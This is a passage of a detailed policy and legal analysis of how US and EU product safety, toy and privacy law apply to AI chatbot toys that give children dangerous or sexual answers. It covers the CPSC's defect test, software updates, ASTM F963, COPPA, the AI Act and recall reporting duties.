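Common Dreams quotes a consumer advocate who argues that corporations can't be trusted to decide whether children's products are safe. The advocate has a point, since a company that pauses sales loses money every day and will want to declare the problem solved. But the stronger objection is that outsiders can't check the decision. Without published criteria, they can't tell whether an approved toy passed a demanding test or its maker only filled in a form. Franz told Giella that it remains unclear how Amazon will approve AI toys, and she wants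 the company to publish its process and involve experts in child development.

Amazon's rule also seems to attach approval to the brand. An approved brand could switch its model supplier and keep its approval, although the toy would then behave differently from the one Amazon reviewed. The rule needs a way to reopen an approval when the model or its instructions change.

The coalition wants AI toys kept off sale until independent testing shows that they are safe, including for children's psychology and development. There is no agreed test for this, and some of the feared effects could take years to appear, so the proposal, read strictly, is an indefinite ban. Some members of the coalition may want that, and Franz has said that there is no place for AI toys in children's lives. But a company that wants to sell a better toy deserves to know whether any test result would be good enough.

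Families who already own the toys benefit least from these measures. Amazon's public statement covers only brands that want to sell in its store and does not address the warnings and refunds the coalition requested.

### How to judge a pause

When a company announces that it has paused or removed an AI toy, these questions help to show how much has changed:

1. **Can you still buy it?** Search for the toy under other sellers, other names and adult age labels, and check again a few days later. Alliance 4 Children's bunny took only 48 hours to come back.
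2. **Does it still talk?** Find out whether the maker has switched off the service, changed it or left it running.
3. **Have owners heard from the company?** A notice on a website doesn't count for much if the maker or retailer has customers' email addresses.
4. **Is there a refund?** This should include any subscription. Alilo charges $4.99 a month for its chatbot, so a company in its position could stop selling a toy and go on earning money from it.
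5. **Does the company name the fault?** "Safety audit" could mean anything. A useful announcement describes the unsafe answers and identifies the model, instructions and filters that were running at the time.
6. **What has to happen before sales resume?** Look for a test with a pass mark that the company published before it knew the result.
7. **Who checks?** An outside tester should examine the repaired toy before it goes back on sale. With Kumma, the public saw PIRG's retest afterwards.
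8. **What happens at the next update?** If the company can change the model the following week without another test, the check covers a toy that may soon no longer exist.

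## Whether US consumer product law reaches the hazard

Suppose an investigator has properly documented, with recordings, dates and version numbers, that Bruno the bear explains matches to small children, and the maker refuses to act. The CPSC can order a company to repair, replace or refund a product, but only if the product meets a legal test that dates from long before toys could hold a conversation.

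A stuffed bear is clearly a **consumer product** under the *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972), which defines the term as "any article, or component part thereof" produced or distributed for sale to a consumer, or for a consumer's personal use or enjoyment, in a home, a school or elsewhere.

The CPSC must also find a **substantial product hazard**. Under the U.S. Code's *Substantial product hazards*, this can be a breach of a safety rule, such as the toy standard, that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. It can also be a defect that creates such a risk because of the pattern of the defect, the number of defective products distributed, the severity of the risk "or otherwise".

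The defect route matters more for Bruno because it applies even if no safety rule covers talking bears. In its reporting rules, the CPSC (2019) starts from the ordinary meaning of "defect", which covers any flaw that makes a product weak, unreliable or unfit for its job. A product can be defective even if the factory built it exactly as designed, and the fault may lie in its warnings or instructions. But a product isn't defective just because it can injure someone. A kitchen knife, for example, has to be sharp to be useful. The agency weighs a product's usefulness against the nature of the risk, the people exposed to it, how obvious the danger is and whether the company should have foreseen misuse.

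The risk then has to be substantial. One defective unit can be enough if the possible injury is serious or likely, but a few units that are unlikely to cause even a minor injury usually aren't enough. The CPSC also considers whether children are at risk.

These definitions fit a set of magnets fairly easily, but they leave room to argue about whether a model on a remote server is part of Bruno the bear, whether a defect can appear after the sale, and what counts as an injury.

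### Is the model part of the bear?

The software on the chip inside Bruno is the part that consumer product law most easily covers, because it was sold as part of the product. CPSC's *Status Report on the Internet of Things (IoT) and Consumer Product Safety* (2019) lists "software as a component of a consumer product" among the technologies the agency's staff were studying.

The model is harder to classify as a consumer product. It runs on a server in a data centre, families don't buy it, and it may be answering millions of people who don't own a toy. The Act doesn't define "article", but most people would use the word for something they could pick up. The staff also wrote in 2019 that the internet of things (everyday objects with a network connection) is an enabling technology and not itself a consumer product. A model supplier could make the same argument about its model.

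However, the family paid for the conversation, and without a model Bruno is an ordinary bear with a speaker in it. The definition covers articles meant for a consumer's use as well as those meant for sale, so it may not matter that nobody sells the server to the family. The CPSC's staff seem comfortable with this reading, since they chose shared e-scooters, which people rent by the ride, as possible case studies for a project on software updates.

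In their 2021 paper on AI, CPSC staff acknowledged that no statute authorises the agency to regulate AI applications specifically, but concluded that its authority covers consumer products with AI integrated into them. The word "integrated" applies more easily to AI that runs on a chip inside the product than to AI that runs on a remote server.

The CPSC may not need to settle this to recall the bears. Its rules include the example of a garage exhaust fan that is supposed to switch on when carbon monoxide reaches a dangerous level, but fails to clear the fumes. The CPSC considers the fan defective even though the cause of the failure is unknown, because people rely on it to clear the fumes. The agency could treat Bruno the same way, because the bear gives children dangerous answers regardless of which computer generated them.

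Whether Bruno's model is a component part matters more for deciding who has to act. US law treats anyone who makes or imports a consumer product as its manufacturer, and a component part can itself be a consumer product. If the model is a component part, its supplier might have to report hazards to the CPSC and could receive a recall order. If it isn't, only the toy company and the businesses that import and sell the bear have those duties.

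Whether the law reaches a hazard depends heavily on the article. A chatbot in a phone app could use the same model as Bruno and give a child the same answer about matches, but the only article involved would be the phone, and recalling it would be odd.

### Can an update create a defect?

If an update makes a heater catch fire, most people would call the heater defective, even if it was safe when sold. The statute's wording supports that view, because it defines a substantial product hazard as a defect that "creates" a substantial risk, in the present tense. Congress did not add that the defect must have existed at the time of sale.

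A company could still argue that a bear sold in sound condition and made unsafe by a later update was never a defective product distributed in commerce. The statute's factors include the number of defective products "distributed in commerce", and Congress defined distribution as selling a product, putting it on the market or holding it for sale, none of which an update does. The CPSC's rules also direct the agency to consider product liability case law, in which courts usually ask whether the product was already defective when it left the seller.

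These objections don't seem strong enough to defeat a recall. The number of products is only one factor, and under the CPSC's rules any single factor could be enough. The rules also cover defects arising from a product's design, contents or instructions "or from some other cause", and that last phrase easily includes a bad update.

CPSC staff use the term *hazardization* for a product becoming unsafe after purchase because it has changed. In 2019 they listed four causes: malicious hacking, defective third-party software, defective updates from the manufacturer, and changes by the owner. One of their examples was a connected gas range that receives an update disabling its temperature limit. They also knew of real cases in which a software update had created a safety risk.

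Two years later, the AI paper went further. CPSC staff wanted to check whether "the next iteration" of any product that learns is still safe and reliable, and to compare how much the product had changed with limits set in advance. This approach would suit Bruno well, since a change of model supplier could take the bear outside those limits overnight.

Both documents carry a notice that the Commission had not reviewed or accepted them, so a company could dismiss them as the opinions of staff. The Commission itself has come close to the issue at least once. According to the law firm Keller and Heckman, it approved a notice for a 2018 hearing that asked how to prevent an internet connection from creating a hazard after a consumer buys a product. The commissioners evidently thought that this could happen, but raising the question did not settle whether they could order a recall.

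Even if the law required a defect at the time of sale, the CPSC could argue that the product was already defective then, because its design allowed a single untested change to remove a safety feature. The 2019 report contains a version of this argument for hacked products, where the staff would look for the security flaw that let the intruder in. The argument works less well for Bruno, because almost any connected product can receive a bad update, and if that alone made a product defective, the CPSC could recall nearly all of them.

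The law's use of the present tense helps the CPSC at the start of a case but may hurt it once the maker has repaired the product. If Bruno's maker repairs the bear in March, it can argue in April that the defect no longer creates any risk. The CPSC would then need to show that the repair was incomplete or might not last.

### What counts as an injury?

In January 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell, Amy Klobuchar and Ed Markey wrote to Peter Feldman, the CPSC's acting chairman. In their letter, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys*, they mentioned toys that discussed sex or helped users find matches and knives, and warned that AI toys might inhibit creativity and disrupt a child's understanding of healthy relationships. They asked what the CPSC had done to make AI toys safe, how many were in circulation, what independent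 testing they went through before sale, and whether the agency needed more authority from Congress.

Feldman replied on 13 February. According to Retail Consumer Products Law, a law firm's blog, he wrote that the CPSC's mission has traditionally concerned reasonably foreseeable risks of physical injury. He added that the agency was not equipped to evaluate mental, emotional or psychological harm, and that doing so would exceed the authority Congress had granted it.

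Three days later, Feldman (2026), in *Keynote Remarks at Toy Fair*, told the toy industry that the CPSC "is not a content regulator". He also excluded physical harm "not proximately caused by a product's physical characteristics or operation". In law, a proximate cause is one connected closely enough to the harm for someone to be held responsible.

He added that the agency's injury data had so far produced no evidence that AI in toys had injured any child. When the senators asked about new powers, he in effect said the CPSC did not need them, as it already had "clear and sufficient statutory authority" over toys that present unreasonable risks of physical injury, including AI toys.

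A speech by an acting chairman is not a rule or a court decision, and a later Commission could read the statute differently. Feldman was still waiting for other commissioners to join him that week, according to Product Safety Letter's *Sessions Nomination Could Create 3-0 Republican CPSC* (2026). But his view matters in practice because the CPSC chooses which cases to pursue. A toy company that receives a complaint about what its talking bear says now has good reason to think the agency will not act.

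### Is Feldman right?

There is a good case that US consumer product law does not cover emotional harm. Congress defined "risk of injury" as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's examples of serious injury include physical injuries such as fractures, concussions and cuts that need stitches, and its examples of defects involve electric shock, strained tendons and carbon monoxide.

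The agency was already focused on physical injury in 2019, when its staff were studying smart toys to identify "physical safety hazards", as the National Law Review reported. They treated privacy as a matter for others unless it came with a risk of injury.

Practical concerns also argue for keeping the CPSC out of content. If it could recall a toy because of what the toy says, parents would soon ask it to rule on toys that discuss whether the Bible really happened or repeat Communist Party talking points. Families disagree about such things, and no laboratory test can settle them. Companies would reasonably complain that a safety agency had started to censor speech. Nobody expects a camping manual to be recalled for explaining how to light a fire.

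However, the definition Feldman relies on does not include the word "physical". It refers to "personal injury" and "illness", and the CPSC tells companies to consider chronic or long-term health effects as well as immediate injuries. If a toy caused serious anxiety disorders in many children, a lawyer could plausibly call that serious or frequent illness. Somebody would still have to prove that the children were ill and that the toy caused it, and the public evidence falls far short of showing either. Feldman may therefore be right not to act on emotional harm today, even if he is wrong that the statute forbids him to.

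His limit on physical harm is harder to defend. Congress wrote the Act to protect people from unreasonable risks of injury "associated with" consumer products, a looser connection than proximate cause. A recall requires a defect that "creates" the risk, which is stricter, but the CPSC already finds defects in labeling, marketing and instructions. In one of its examples, shoes are defective because the company labels and markets them for long-distance running, which can injure the muscles or tendons of a runner wearing them. Another example is a power tool with inadequate instructions and safety warnings.

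Feldman could answer that those words are about the product itself, while a lesson about matches is not. That difference is real and would also explain why nobody recalls the camping manual. But if Bruno told a child to open its battery compartment and swallow what is inside, those words would be about the product too. The CPSC could surely treat them as defective instructions if they were printed in a leaflet in the box, and it would be strange if the agency lost that power because the bear spoke them aloud.

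The lack of recorded injuries does not prove that these products are safe. The CPSC gives the example of a power tool that is defective "although there are no reports of injury", and it tells companies not to wait for a serious injury before they report a danger. Injury records can also miss burns caused by following a toy's advice. CPSC staff later reported that when the agency asked for comments on connected products in 2018, several people suggested marking such products in its hospital injury data.

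Feldman may well be right that the agency isn't equipped for this work, but a shortage of experts doesn't change what the statute means. Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* describes more than a year of cuts, after which former staff fear that the agency is weaker than ever. Feldman said in the same speech, however, that the CPSC was hiring people with AI expertise, mainly to improve its own data and enforcement, and some of them could presumably test products like the bear.

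### Four cases

Suppose a robot mower is designed to stop its blades when it detects a person, but an update breaks the detection and the mower keeps going towards a child lying in the grass. This would be one of the easiest cases for the CPSC. The mower is an article, its blades cause the injury, and the injury is physical and severe. Comparing the mower with a kitchen knife wouldn't help its maker, because a mower needs sharp blades to cut grass but doesn't need to keep running when a child is in the way. The maker could argue only that the mower was safe when sold, which is a weak defence for the reasons above. Even on Feldman's reading, the agency could act before anybody was hurt.

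The FTC might also investigate if the company kept advertising that the mower can detect people. But the case would be about false advertising, and stopping the advertisements would leave the mower as dangerous as before.

If an update silences a smoke alarm and a family sleeps through a fire, the alarm has failed to protect them from a danger that came from something else. The same is true of the exhaust fan, which the CPSC calls defective, and that similarity weakens any argument by the alarm's maker that the fire caused the injuries. The family also had no way of noticing the problem, which counts against the maker when the agency considers how obvious the risk was. In 2019 the CPSC staff gave almost the same example, an update to a home security system that disables a smoke alarm without the owner's knowledge.

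If a hacker silenced the alarm, the FTC would have a stronger reason to get involved. In a comment to the CPSC, FTC staff warned that an intruder with access to a connected lock, garage door or burglar alarm could endanger people's physical safety. The FTC also said it could act against companies that misrepresent their security practices in their certifications. Both agencies could therefore act on the same alarm, with the CPSC seeking a repair and the FTC pursuing the company's misrepresentation of its security.

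The alarm is also a problem for Feldman's distinction between operation and content. An alarm protects people only by giving them information. If failing to warn counts as part of a product's operation, it isn't obvious why giving a dangerous instruction should not.

Suppose Bruno the bear tells a four-year-old how to light a match, and the next morning the child finds a box of matches in the kitchen and gets badly burned. The injury is physical, and the CPSC includes severe burns in its list of grievous injuries. Most of the factors the agency weighs also count against the maker. A lesson in lighting matches has no value in a toy for a child this young, the parents couldn't see the danger, and it is foreseeable that a small child will copy a favourite toy.

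The maker's best defence is that several things had to happen between the conversation and the burn, and that an adult had left the box within reach. CPSC staff anticipated this kind of problem in 2019 with the example of a GPS watch whose defective update leads its owner into a hazardous area, where the owner falls. They described such injuries as "facilitated by, but not directly caused by" the device, and called them a challenge. Bruno's part in the burn is similar, except that an adult wearing a watch is better able than a child to notice the danger.

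Much may depend on whether "physical" also describes "operation" in Feldman's phrase about a product's "physical characteristics or operation". If it does, speech is excluded; otherwise, talking is part of the bear's operation, and the burn could fall within the agency's authority. Feldman used the phrase just after saying that the CPSC doesn't regulate content, so he probably meant to exclude speech. The CPSC therefore has a respectable legal argument for recalling Bruno, but Feldman, its leader, is unlikely to use it.

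The FTC could challenge the toy's marketing instead. In a letter dated 12 March 2026 (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026), Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand quoted advertisements that call AI toys "a safe, gentle friend". They urged the FTC to seek a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is pending, to halt unfair or deceptive marketing. They also supported the FTC's existing investigation of AI companion products. If Bruno's maker advertises a safe friend and sells a bear that teaches children to light matches, the FTC can challenge the advertisement without showing that the bear caused the burn. But an order against marketing, like a stop sale, would not cover the 30,000 bears already in homes.

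In the last case, Bruno talks to a child about sex. Many parents would find this worse than the lesson about matches, but it is the weakest of the four cases for the CPSC. Without a physical injury, the agency would have to argue that the conversation created a substantial risk of psychological injury or illness. Feldman has ruled out that argument, and even a more willing chairman would struggle to prove the risk from transcripts. The position could change if the conversation included something physically dangerous. Kumma, for example, also explained how to tie someone up, and a child who tried it on a younger brother could hurt him. The CPSC would then face the same argument about causation as with the matches.

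The FTC looks like the better agency for this case, because a company that sells a bear as suitable for three-year-olds makes a claim that the bear's sexual conversations contradict. The children's privacy law would be less useful because it covers the personal information that companies collect from children under 13. It could reach the recordings of what the child said, but not the bear's replies.

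### Cars and medical devices

The CPSC has no authority over motor vehicles and their equipment, medical devices, drugs, aircraft, food, tobacco and certain other products, because Congress excluded them from the definition of a consumer product. If an update makes a car fail to respond to pedestrians, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration handles it, even if the same programming error affected the mower. That agency presumably also covers a voice assistant built into the dashboard, but a talking toy left in the car is still under the CPSC's authority.

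Whether a product is a medical device can depend on how the company describes it, because a medical device is generally something its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration clearly has jurisdiction over insulin pumps. The CPSC has jurisdiction over Bruno, a bear sold as a friend, but Bruno would probably be a medical device if it were sold as a treatment for childhood anxiety.

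Some toy sellers already come close to making medical claims. The advertisements quoted in the letter from Senator Gillibrand's office promise to meet children's "emotional needs" and to help them "express feelings and build confidence". If a seller also promised to treat a mental disorder, the Food and Drug Administration could become involved, and it could hardly ignore the psychological effects of a product sold as a psychological treatment.

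## What toy safety rules require of AI toys

A regulator has an easier case when a toy breaks a written safety rule, because that leaves less room to argue about what counts as a defect. Toys are subject to many such rules, and in both the United States and the European Union, a company has to show that a toy meets them before selling it. The maker of Bruno the bear would have to go through the whole procedure, but almost none of it concerns the bear's conversations.

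### The American toy standard

ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards, first approved its toy standard, F963, in 1986. The standard was voluntary until Congress made it federal law in section 106 of the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. The current regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires every toy to comply with all applicable provisions of the 2023 version, F963-23. *ASTM F963 23* (2023) covers toys for children under 14, though some requirements have different age limits.

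A laboratory testing Bruno would drop the bear, twist its eyes and pull at its seams, then check whether any piece that came off was small enough to choke a toddler. It would check that a child couldn't reach the batteries without a tool, test any loose magnets, look for lead and other restricted chemicals, and measure how loud the speaker is and how fast the plush burns. It would not test how the bear answers dangerous questions, such as how to light a match.

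ASTM International says its toy safety standard, F963, addresses hazards that may arise from a toy's construction, normal use or a certain degree of abuse. It says the latest revision dealt with issues such as battery access, projectiles and sound levels. The standard lists particular hazards and has no general requirement that a toy be safe. A hazard not on the list has to be judged under the defect test.

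For toys meant mainly for children of 12 or under, the company must send samples to an independent laboratory that the CPSC has accepted. If they pass, the importer (or the manufacturer, for a toy made in the United States) issues a Children's Product Certificate. The certificate lists the applicable rules, the laboratory, and the dates and places of manufacture and testing. Since 8 July 2026, importers have had to file the certificate data electronically before the goods arrive. Arnold & Porter's *Feldman's Enforcement-First Message* (2026) gives January 2027 as the start date for goods that come through foreign trade zones. The filing should help the CPSC identify suspicious shipments, but Bruno's certificate could be entirely accurate without identifying the language model the bear uses.

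### Does an update require a new test?

Under the CPSC's testing rules, a company must retest a children's product after a **material change**. This is a change in the design, manufacturing process or source of component parts that a careful manufacturer knows, or should know, could affect whether the product complies with the applicable rules.

That definition does not exclude software. If new firmware doubled the volume of Bruno's speaker, the bear might exceed the sound limits, and the maker should test it again. The maker should presumably also retest it after an update to how the battery charges, if the update could affect whether the bear meets a requirement on overheating.

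F963 has no requirements on speech, so the maker could switch to another supplier's language model, delete the content filter and rewrite the model's instructions without making a material change. Changing the glue on the bear's nose, however, might well require retesting the toy.

Another problem is that the rules on testing and certificates apply only to products that a company is about to sell. If the maker sent the louder firmware to the 30,000 Brunos it had already sold, it would need a new certificate for the next batch from the factory, but it wouldn't have to certify the old bears again.

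### Who might write a rule about speech?

In his February 2026 speech, CPSC Acting Chairman Feldman said the agency was looking to the toy industry to set standards. He mentioned the agency's long cooperation with the F963 committee and pointed out that updates to the standard become mandatory. Under section 106, this private committee could therefore write a federal rule on what toys may tell children. A revision becomes federal law 180 days after ASTM notifies the CPSC of it, unless the agency decides within 90 days that it doesn't improve safety.

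There was little sign in 2026 of a revision to F963, ASTM International's toy safety standard, that would cover AI. ASTM International's *Subcommittee F15.22 on Toy Safety* lists seven proposed revisions. The one with the highest number, probably the newest, dates from July 2024 and concerns water beads (ASTM International, *Revision of F963-23 Standard Consumer Safety Specification for Toy Safety*, 2024). Members may be discussing AI without having opened a formal proposal.

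ASTM has gone further with F3463, its general guide to connected consumer products, which it revised to include AI. In ASTM International's *ASTM Revises Connected Consumer Products Standard*, ASTM member Travis Norton recommends a safety assessment before any consumer product that uses AI goes on the market. That would suit Bruno, but section 106 makes only F963 mandatory, so a toy company does not have to follow F3463.

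The Toy Association, the American industry's trade group, is working on its own guidelines. In March, its *AI in Toys* (2026) promised "rigorous, voluntary AI guidelines" drawn up with member companies and outside lawyers. AI-enabled toys were still among the association's safety priorities in September, according to Hill's *The Policy of Play* (2026). The association also has considerable influence over the mandatory standard because Joan Lawrence, its senior vice president of standards, chairs ASTM's toy safety subcommittee.

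Voluntary guidelines could help a well-intentioned company, but they don't bind an anonymous seller on a marketplace. Moving them into the F963 standard would bind that seller too. More importantly for AI toys, it would require the maker to test a toy again after switching its model. A new model could affect compliance with a requirement on speech, so the switch would become a material change.

The committee would first need a test that a laboratory could run, with a set number of conversations and a maximum failure rate. Agreeing on such a test would be much harder than agreeing on a limit for magnets. The committee would also need the CPSC not to object. Feldman wants standards to match his reading of the law, which is that the agency deals with physical injury, so a clause on sexual talk or emotional attachment would probably fail. A narrower clause that forbids toys from telling small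 children how to do something physically dangerous might have a chance.

A U.S. Senate bill, the *Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act of 2026* (2026), would only have federal officials draw up a joint action plan on AI toys, with recommendations on legislation, disclosure to consumers and safety standards.

Some states have moved faster by legislating on chatbots in general. The Toy Association reported in March 2026 that the Oregon and Washington legislatures had passed bills that prohibit sexually explicit content and require safeguards for users who express thoughts of self-harm. The bills also restrict chatbots that encourage emotional dependence or attachment. The association thinks such laws could apply to all kinds of AI products, presumably including toys. They come closer to regulating Bruno's conversation than F963 does, but they might not cover a lesson about matches.

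### What children's privacy law adds

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, or COPPA, covers online services that are aimed at children under 13 and collect personal information, including recordings of a child's voice. Bruno's maker has to tell parents what it collects and who receives it, and get a parent's verifiable consent. It also has to keep the recordings secure and delete them when it no longer needs them. The Federal Trade Commission can seek penalties from companies that don't comply. In 2018 the toy maker VTech paid $650,000 to settle the agency's first children's privacy case over connected toys.

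COPPA also has a material change rule, which works better here than the toy standard's. A company must get new parental consent before it materially changes how it collects, uses or discloses a child's information. If Bruno's maker starts sending recordings to a different model supplier, it may have to ask parents again, depending on what they originally agreed to. Parents could then learn of a switch that toy laboratories would not examine.

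The COPPA notice would only explain where the recordings go. A company can comply fully with COPPA and still sell a bear that teaches children to light matches. The Toy Association's statement on connected toys makes a similar distinction, citing more than 100 standards and tests for physical safety and treating online safety as a separate subject. A dangerous answer from a toy doesn't fit neatly into either category.

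### Europe's general safety requirement

Europe's Toy Safety Directive of 2009 has a catch-all requirement that toys must not endanger the safety or health of children who use them as intended or in a foreseeable way, bearing in mind how children behave. It also has specific requirements for mechanical, chemical, electrical and other hazards. A company that follows the official European standards for toys, mainly the EN 71 series, can usually assess its own product and attach the CE mark, its declaration that the toy complies. If the standards don't cover the toy, an independent laboratory called a notified body has to examine it.

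There is a decent argument that Bruno breaks EU toy law today, because a child who chats with the bear is using it as intended, and an answer about matches puts that child at risk. Toys have to meet the requirements for as long as people can be expected to use them, so the maker can't defend Bruno by saying the bear was safe when it was sold.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025) will replace the Directive. It entered into force on 1 January 2026 and mostly applies from 1 August 2030. Baker McKenzie (2026) confirms that products placed on the market before that date must comply with the Directive. Shops can keep selling older stock afterwards, so a Bruno sold at Christmas 2030 could be one that its maker assessed under the 2009 rules.

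Most of the new detail concerns chemicals, including a ban on the intentional use of PFAS, a large family of very persistent substances. The legislators chose not to write particular requirements for AI. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, leave AI hazards to the AI Act and cybersecurity to other laws. Eduverse's *Toy Safety Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2025/2509)* notes that toys with radio functions, such as wifi, already have privacy duties under the Radio Equipment Directive. The general safety requirement still applies to AI toys because the recitals rule out only particular requirements.

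Some marketplace sellers list toys for ages 16 to 18 to avoid the toy rules, but this probably wouldn't exempt a plush bear advertised to toddlers. The definition of a toy depends on whether a parent could reasonably assume that the product is for play by children under 14. A chatbot app on a phone is outside the regulation, which excludes ordinary computers and interactive software for leisure.

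### What happened to mental health

The European Commission's 2023 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2023)462*, would have gone much further. It extended the general safety requirement to children's psychological and mental health, well-being and cognitive development. Under that wording, a regulator could have acted against a toy if there was evidence that it made children anxious or overly attached.

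The Council, which represents the member states, preferred a softer version. Under its text, the safety assessment would take account of mental health risks from connected toys "where appropriate", according to a European Parliament summary. The final regulation puts this in a recital. The article on safety assessments doesn't mention mental health, but it requires makers of AI and connected toys to consider children's particular vulnerabilities.

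It is unclear how much protection is left. The binding text forbids risks to "health" without limiting the word to physical health, and the recital is good evidence that legislators had mental health in mind too. A toy company's lawyer would answer that legislators considered explicit wording on mental health and removed it. The argument for covering mental health is still stronger than in the United States, where the head of the agency has rejected the idea, but a European authority would have to make the case itself.

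### Updates and the product passport

Under the new regulation, a digital modification made after sale is **substantial** if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. Anyone who makes such a modification and then supplies the toy takes on the manufacturer's duties, but parents who rewrite their own toy's instructions do not.

This seems to be aimed at other businesses that alter a toy, and it fits Bruno's February switch poorly. Because the maker planned the switch, it may not count as substantial, however dangerous the result. Other provisions cover the gap. The maker already has the manufacturer's duties, the bear has to remain safe throughout its expected use, and the maker has to update its safety assessment whenever relevant information becomes available. A report that the new model explains matches surely counts as relevant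 information. But the regulation doesn't clearly require an outside test before the update goes out.

From 2030, toys will also need a **digital product passport**, a set of compliance data that a parent can open by scanning a code on the toy. The manufacturer must keep it accurate and up to date, and it must stay available for ten years even if the company goes bankrupt. The passport will link to an EU website where people can report dangerous toys.

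However, each passport belongs to a toy model, which the European Union defines as a group of toys with the same design, technical characteristics, materials and manufacturing process. That works for magnets, but Bruno's passport would be far more useful if it also listed the current language model and the date of the last change. The article that sets out the passport requires neither. The Commission still has to settle the technical details, so it could perhaps improve this.

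### Is a talking bear a high-risk AI system?

Toy law leaves AI hazards to the AI Act, whose heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Ferrario (2026) explains in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that these systems need an assessment before sale, monitoring afterwards and a new assessment after a substantial modification. The EU has postponed these duties, and they will apply to Bruno only if the Act classifies it as high-risk.

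An AI system in a toy is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of the toy or a toy in its own right, and toy law must require an independent body to assess the toy before sale.

The Act defines a safety component as a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health or safety. If Bruno's content filter uses AI, it easily meets this definition, because its purpose is to stop dangerous answers. The language model is less certain. Its failure can endanger a child who follows the advice, but the maker could argue that the model is there to entertain, and that its answer is too indirect a cause of any burn. If the maker won that argument, a bear with an AI filter could be high-risk while an identical bear with no filter was not, which would reward companies for leaving the filter out. This is a good reason to count the model as a safety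 component too.

The second condition for a maker to assess its own toy under the new regulation is that official standards cover all the relevant safety requirements identified in its safety assessment. The EN 71 series was not written for chatbots. The Toy Association's *Toy Fair® Safety & Legislative Seminar Tackles Industry-Impacting Issues* (2026) reports that the series needs changes before 2030, but unless a new standard covers dangerous speech, a maker that lists it as a hazard will need a notified body. A maker that leaves it out can assess the toy without one, so the honest maker pays more, at least until an authority checks the other's documents.

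A recital in the new regulation may close this loophole. It provides that a toy's high-risk status shouldn't depend on whether the maker used official standards to opt out of an outside assessment. On a broad reading, Bruno would meet the second condition either way. But the test in the AI Act is whether the toy has to undergo outside assessment, and a maker could argue that a recital in a different law can't change that. The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate cybersecurity law, also requires outside assessment of internet-connected toys that speak, unless the maker applies suitable standards or certification. But that assessment covers security and doesn't settle the question under toy law.

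Bruno therefore probably meets the first condition because of its filter, and meets the second if its maker takes dangerous speech seriously or if the broad reading of the recital is right. A careful company should plan for the toy to be classified as high-risk.

Even a high-risk classification would not settle which bears an assessment covers. Ferrario argues that the AI Act has no test of its own for whether two systems in use at the same time count as the same system, and largely leaves this to the laws for each sector. For toys, the relevant test is the definition of a toy model, which refers to materials and manufacturing processes. Two Bruno bears from the same production line could run different language models, chosen by their owners, and still appear to be the same product under that definition.

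Even if Bruno isn't high-risk, the AI Act bans systems that exploit a child's age to distort behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban might cover a toy that pressures children not to leave, but it applies much less clearly to a bear that simply answers a question about matches.

| Hazard | US rule | EU rule now | EU rule from 1 August 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
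| Small parts, magnets, batteries, chemicals | F963 and related federal limits, with independent testing | Particular requirements of the 2009 Directive | Similar requirements, with stricter chemical limits |
| A speaker that is too loud | F963 sound limits | Directive's sound requirements | Limits on impulse and continuous noise |
| Instructions for lighting a match | None in F963; only the general defect test | Arguably the general safety requirement | The same, plus AI Act duties if the toy is high-risk |
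| Sexual talk or emotional harm | No federal toy rule; chatbot laws in some states | Unclear whether "health" includes mental health | Still arguable; a recital mentions mental health "where appropriate" |
| Recording a child's voice | COPPA | Data protection law and the Radio Equipment Directive | Data protection law and product security rules |
| An update that makes a sold toy unsafe | No retest of toys already sold | Toy must stay safe for its expected period of use | The same, plus an updated safety assessment |

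## How a US recall is reported, negotiated and ordered

If the CPSC accepts that Bruno's lessons about matches make the bear a substantial product hazard, it still has to persuade the maker to recall the 30,000 bears in children's bedrooms or start a legal case to force a recall. Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Pivots in the Name of Pragmatism* (2026) describes such cases as relatively rare. Two prominent recent ones, against Amazon and the baby products company Leachco, each lasted more than four years.

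### The 24-hour clock

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, requires manufacturers, distributors and retailers to tell the CPSC "immediately" once they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial product hazard. The same duty applies to a product that breaks a safety rule or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The Code of Federal Regulations defines "immediately" as within 24 hours.

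CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions* allows a company that is truly uncertain whether it must report to investigate before the reporting deadline starts, normally for no more than 10 working days. After that, the agency presumes that the company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found, so a company can't postpone the deadline by leaving complaints unread.

Suppose a parent's recording of Bruno reaches the maker on Monday 8 February 2027. If it clearly shows the bear explaining how to strike a match, the maker has to report by Tuesday. If the maker needs to check that the recording is genuine, it has ten working days, until 23 February (weekends and Presidents' Day don't count), and then another 24 hours to file. That seems generous, because the maker can look up the conversation on its own server, provided it hasn't deleted the transcript. A heater company might have to get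 the burnt heater back and take it apart.

The duty to report can arise before anyone is hurt, because the CPSC rules list test reports, customer complaints and quality control data among the information that can trigger it. A maker that runs thousands of simulated conversations overnight may therefore find something it has to report by the next day. A competitor that never tests will have less to report, so the duty gives makers an unfortunate incentive not to test.

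A company that fails to report a hazard can face civil penalties, and its managers can face prosecution. Executives of the appliance maker Gree, whose dehumidifiers could catch fire, were found guilty, according to a 2023 statement in CPSC's *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman's Statements*. But penalties are uncommon. The agency announced only two civil penalties in 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *It Takes Three to Quorum* (2026).

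### Fast Track and the negotiated recall

After a report, CPSC staff examine the product and may make a **preliminary determination** that it presents a substantial product hazard. The determination is the staff's opinion and doesn't oblige the company to act. Many reports lead to no corrective action because the staff conclude that the hazard isn't substantial.

Under the **Fast Track** programme, the staff make no preliminary determination if the company stops selling the product and starts a recall within 20 working days of its report.

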